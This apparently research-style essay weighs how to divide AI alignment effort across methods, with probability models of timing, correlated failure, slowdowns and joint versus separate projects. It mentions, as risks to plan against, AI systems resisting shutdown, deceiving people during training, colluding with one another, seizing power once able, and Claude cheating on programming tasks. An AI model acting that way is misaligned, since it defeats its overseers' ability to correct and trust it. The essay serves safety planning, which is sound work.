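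If a field spends the first half of 2027 only on its favourite method and that method fails, it will be too late to start the slow alternatives. Early diversity is worth most when there is no time to start slow methods later. The slowest methods should also start first, even if quicker ones look slightly better, because the quick ones can still start later.

### Verdicts that come too late

If no decisive result can arrive before people have to rely on a method, trials can't tell them which one to choose. Suppose they can use only one of five methods, and their best guesses put the chances of success at 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10%. Choosing the most promising one gives them a 30% chance of success, however many of the five they have been trying. That method should get all the effort, unless work on the others would improve the guesses.

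Using several methods together, which safety engineers call defence in depth, can be safer than relying on one. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten methods that each fail 10% of the time, where any one working method is enough to prevent disaster. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If all ten methods fail under exactly the same conditions, it is 10%, the same as with a single method.

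Alignment methods probably share some causes of failure but not all. Suppose a shared flaw defeats every method 5% of the time, and the rest of the time each method fails independently with a probability of about 5.3%, so that each still fails 10% of the time overall. Two methods would then both fail 5.3% of the time, and ten would all fail 5.0% of the time. The second method provides nearly all of the gain. After that, adding one method without the shared flaw would help more than adding any number of methods with it.

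This kind of variety helps only if the methods stay in use to the end and work together. Dung and Mai think developers can easily combine training on human feedback with training on AI feedback, for example, but that some more ambitious proposals would require a different way of building AI.

They also suggest holding methods in reserve. If AI systems began to resist shutdown, for example, developers could switch to a form of training that makes such resistance less likely. A reserve is useful only if the warning comes while there is still time to switch.

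### When the verdict needs the future system

Some alignment methods can't get a real test until there is a system powerful enough to show whether they work. The arrival of that system is also the deadline, because if it is misaligned, nobody may be able to act on the result. A drug company's patent, by contrast, expires on the same date however long a trial takes.

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares testing an AI before it can seize power to testing a co-worker called Bob before making him the dictator of a country. You could first make him the pretend dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his position. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still refuse him the job, so you would learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army. Researchers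 can trick an AI into believing it could seize power, but an AI they can trick is weaker than the one they are worried about. Any conclusion about the stronger AI depends on a theory of how AI minds change as they grow more capable, and nobody can test that theory in advance.

Slowing AI development doesn't remove this difficulty. Delaying the system by two years moves both its arrival S and the deadline T by two years, so the number of decisive rounds stays the same. The extra time all comes before S, when researchers can gather evidence only from systems that already exist.

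The value of that extra evidence depends on how well present tests predict the later result. Suppose each method has a 20% chance of working on the future system. A present test passes every method that will work, but also a quarter of those that won't. So two in five methods pass, and half of those will work. Researchers use a method that has passed if they have one, and otherwise pick an untested one.

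| Tests before the system arrives | Chance that the chosen method works |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Two rounds, one method in each | 39% |
| Six rounds, one method in each | 49% |
| Two rounds, three methods in each | 49% |
| Any number | at most 50% |

If a test takes six months and the system is a year away, researchers who test one method at a time reach 39%. A two-year slowdown would give them six rounds and raise this to 49%. Testing three methods at once would also raise it to 49%, without the slowdown. Early diversity can therefore partly replace extra time when the evidence comes from present systems, and people who expect no slowdown have more reason to start several methods now.

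Adding a different test could raise the chance above 50%, which more time or more methods cannot do. If the second test had the same error rate as the first and their errors were independent, a method that passed both would have an 80% chance of working. In that case, adding different tests may be worth more than adding different methods.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates how much time different levels of political will might allow for safety work. Strong international cooperation might give ten years, action by the US government one to three years, and a leading company acting alone two to nine months. With a new generation of models every six months, that is 20 rounds, two to six rounds, and at most one round, respectively.

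AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends the longest of these, in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt and warns that even five years might not be enough.

The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. A company nine months ahead of its rivals could use up its lead before building a dangerous system, which would allow one more round with a weaker generation. If it instead built the system and waited nine months before relying on it, T would move and S would not. The company would then get some decisive rounds, but would have a possibly dangerous system on its computers throughout.

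In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith prefers restraint at each new level of capability to a single long pause. *AI 2040* describes a partly similar plan, in which many people would have years to work with AIs of roughly human level. They would get decisive results about those systems, but not about much stronger ones.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* goes further and argues that developers don't have to take one enormous step. They might train an AI that they can trust with research tasks that take a person 12 months, and have it build one that they can trust with 24-month tasks. Each generation would only have to align a slightly more capable successor. If this works, developers can learn from the results of one method before choosing the next.

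A critic replied that the proposal assumes most of what it needs to show. The critic pointed out that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, and that checking a program is much easier than checking whether a change to an AI has made it more trustworthy. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* takes a position between the two. It accepts that every plan relies on evidence from a stand-in for the real problem, but argues that people can make the steps smaller, for instance by testing superhuman systems with limited tests that people would survive. Most of its suggestions would require much less competition between AI developers.

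Delay also does harm, because other dangers continue in the meantime. Carlsmith assumes that about 0.75% of people die each year and that the yearly risk of a non-AI catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples civilization is 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of delay must reduce the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to be worthwhile. In the example with the imperfect test, researchers who test one method at a time gain about five points a year from the two-year slowdown. After that, they can gain only about one more point, however long they wait, unless somebody invents a better test.

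### Eight units of effort

A small field can divide its effort among so many methods that none gets a fair trial. Suppose it has time for only one round and has eight units of effort, where a unit might be one team working for a year.

| How the field divides its effort | Chance for each method | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| One unit on each of eight methods | 5% | 34% |
| Two units on each of four methods | 20% | 59% |
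| All eight units on one method | 45% | 45% |

Backing four methods is best here because giving a method a second unit makes it four times as likely to work, while giving it six more only slightly more than doubles its chance. Backing all eight methods is worse than concentrating on one.

Nobody knows the real numbers, and small changes in them can change the answer. If four units gave a method more than a 36% chance of working, backing two methods would be better than backing four. The table also assumes that methods succeed or fail independently. If all four depended on one idea that was as likely to be wrong as right, the chance that at least one worked would fall from 59% to 44%, and concentrating on one method would be very slightly better.

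*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, written when there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers in the world, argued that the field was scattered in this way, with few people working on the central problem of supervising systems more capable than humans. Many did abstract theory with little connection to real models, and most of the others did loosely related work, hoping it would prove useful. A field like that can look diverse even when hardly any serious methods are being tried.

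### Whether more researchers save time

Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, has argued that leading alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many of them would not finish the job in about a quarter of the time. Each tends to take a new direction, so Paul Christiano's research and Yudkowsky's do little to speed each other up. Soares tried several times to get leading researchers to work in the same direction, but failed. In a deliberately crude model, every direction leads to a solution but takes 30 years, so adding more directions doesn't produce a solution any sooner.

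Many who replied thought that researchers should spread out anyway, because nobody knows how long each path is. Suppose each direction has the same chance of success every year and takes 30 years on average. With one researcher on each of ten directions, the first success comes after three years on average, as soon as if all ten had worked together perfectly on one. If the deadline is five years away, the chance of at least one success in time is 15% with one direction and 81% with ten.

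But if every direction needs four years of groundwork before it has any chance of success, the figure for ten directions falls to 28%, and with a deadline three years away it is zero. Working in parallel raises the chance that somebody gets lucky, but it doesn't shorten the groundwork.

Others in the debate pointed out that failures help too, because they show newcomers which approaches to avoid. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, supports a range of research agendas that might prove useful in different futures.

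Opponents of spreading out also had good arguments. If several people independently choose similar research plans because each finds them the most promising, it would be odd to move some of those people to other plans just for variety. Alignment work may also be of little use until it is fully mature, which favours putting all effort into the approach most likely to suit the AI that companies actually build. One participant thought AI was already so close that researchers should improve existing ideas and persuade companies to use them.

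Several people suggested exploring first and concentrating later. That works if there are at least two rounds, one to find the promising methods and one to develop them. With a single round, the field has to choose a division of effort and keep to it, as in the example with eight units.

Some research takes a long time no matter how many people work on it. In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares imagines that alignment requires 1,000 person-years of work. Many people can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces, each of which must follow a single line of thought. If advanced AI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer is fatal, even if all 900 person-years of parallel work get done in exchange. The 25-year pieces would not be finished in time. Soares thinks theoretical work is often of this slower kind, because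 a field may first have to build on slightly wrong concepts and then wait for a new generation to replace them.

This is a strong argument for starting slow lines of research early, but only if the deadline leaves time for them to finish. With a deadline in 2027 or 2028, a 25-year project started today would finish far too late, even if a slowdown added ten years. Automation might let it finish in time. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a scenario in which 10,000 AI researchers work at ten times human speed, so 25 years of thought would take two and a half. However, the essay notes that research that has to proceed step by step could still be an obstacle.

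### Methods that fail together

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods to see which conditions could make each one fail. Three fit easily into how companies train AI today: human feedback, AI feedback, and using weaker models to train stronger ones. The other four are further from current practice. In *debate*, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In *representation engineering*, researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to a trait such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them. *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. In *iterated amplification*, a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined result.

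They considered seven conditions, including sudden jumps in capability, AIs that start to deceive people early in training, and AIs that collude with one another. Counting the conditions to which every method in a combination is vulnerable gives this comparison:

| Methods used together | Conditions that could defeat all of them |
|---|---|
| Human feedback, AI feedback, and weak models training strong ones | 5 of 7 |
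| Debate and representation engineering | 1 of 7 |
| Representation engineering and Scientist AI | 0 of 7 |

A developer who uses all three of today's convenient methods has less protection than one might expect from three methods. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Their one shared weakness is that alignment training may carry over badly to new situations, a problem for six of the seven methods. Representation engineering and Scientist AI share no weakness by this count, but nobody knows whether developers could combine Scientist AI with current models, and it would probably be much less capable than its rivals for some time.

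Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests more on judgment than on experiments. Counting the conditions under which methods fail also ignores how likely each condition is, but it still guides a funder better than counting methods does. A somewhat less reliable method that fails in different circumstances may add more safety than a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

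### Quick results and late ideas

Researchers need results to publish and win grants, so they may all choose methods that give results soon. *PSA*, a 2026 forum post, started an argument about this by claiming that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligent AI. One commenter suggested that people who want to align current systems will tend towards methods that depend on the model being weak, because those are the easiest to get working now. A field like this could be testing many methods that would all stop working at the same point.

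Another commenter thought that a few hundred people were doing direct alignment work, and that much of what they learned from current models would still matter for stronger ones. But the commenter agreed that methods meant to work at any level of capability had received far less investment than gradual improvements, and saw a real chance that gradual improvements would fail if AI began to improve very fast.

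The models give some support to both. Only quick tests can guide a choice before the deadline, so it is reasonable for them to attract a lot of effort. But they need the least early commitment, because researchers can run them at any time. A funder who wants more early diversity should therefore look mainly at slow methods, which researchers neglect when their next grant depends on this year's results.

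Early commitments can also use up resources needed for methods that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose the field with eight units backs three methods with two units each and keeps two units in reserve. If the reserve goes unused, the chance that at least one method works is 49%, compared with 59% for backing four methods at once. But if somebody invents a method that has a 40% chance of working with two units, in time to develop it, the chance that at least one method works rises to 69%. Keeping the reserve is worthwhile if such an invention is more likely than not.

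That calculation holds only if the fourth existing method is too slow to start late. If the field could still start it after waiting to see whether new ideas turned up, it would lose nothing by holding resources in reserve. A long outcome lag therefore increases both the value of early diversity and the loss from keeping resources free for new ideas.

### One joint project or several groups

The example with eight units assumed that somebody could divide the effort by plan, as a single joint project can. Suppose instead that four groups have two units each and choose among four equally promising methods without consulting one another. On average, they try only 2.7 of the four methods. If two groups that pick the same method achieve no more than one would, the chance that at least one method works is 45%, compared with 59% under the plan. If all four groups choose the same method, the chance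 is 20%.

The joint project loses this advantage if its plan rests on a bad idea. A 24% chance that one mistaken assumption ruins all four of its methods would bring it down to 45% as well, provided separate groups would not make the same mistake. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* describes a mild version of this risk. For a decade or more, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was the default place for people worried about AI to give money or look for work. Because it kept much of its research secret, outsiders often didn't know what it had tried or why it had failed.

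While results are pending, groups can stay separate and still avoid duplicating each other's work by telling each other what they are starting. Sharing plans would bring them close to the 59% and, unlike sharing results, does not expose them to one another's early bad luck. Once results come in, sharing them quickly has the mixed effects described earlier, including free-riding.

The AI Futures Project's plan combines separate groups with very fast sharing. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, companies in several countries would reach comparable capability and would have to publish the architectures, training methods and alignment techniques they use in their most advanced training. This should speed up safety research, but by itself it gives nobody a reason to work on an unpopular method.

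Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will adopt Scientist AI or iterated amplification, because both would be expensive or less capable than competing approaches. A well-funded public project might be better placed to pursue them, since it would not face the same competition.

Carlsmith's main worry about a single project, or a single dominant country, is that it could concentrate power dangerously. Within a country, a government can restrain AI companies without building AI itself, just as the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft without making any. Carlsmith thinks it is much harder to keep regulating AI separate from building it between countries, because there is no neutral body to regulate them.

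Separate groups may also find it harder to slow down. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If you expect the rival to rush, you have a reason to rush too. But if you expect it to hold back, holding back is probably best for you too, so the two countries could gain time without merging their projects.

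Once separate groups start to use their methods, relying on different ones can raise the risk of disaster in a way that it doesn't for a joint project. Suppose four developers each build a powerful system using a different method with an 80% chance of working. If a single misaligned system is enough for a disaster, all four methods have to work, and the chance of that is 41%. If all four used the same method, and it worked either for everyone or for no one, the chance of avoiding disaster would be 80%. If every developer could use all four methods together, with any one of them enough, the chance would be 99.8%, again assuming that each method works everywhere or nowhere. Separate groups should therefore test different methods early on, but share their findings in time for each group to use several.
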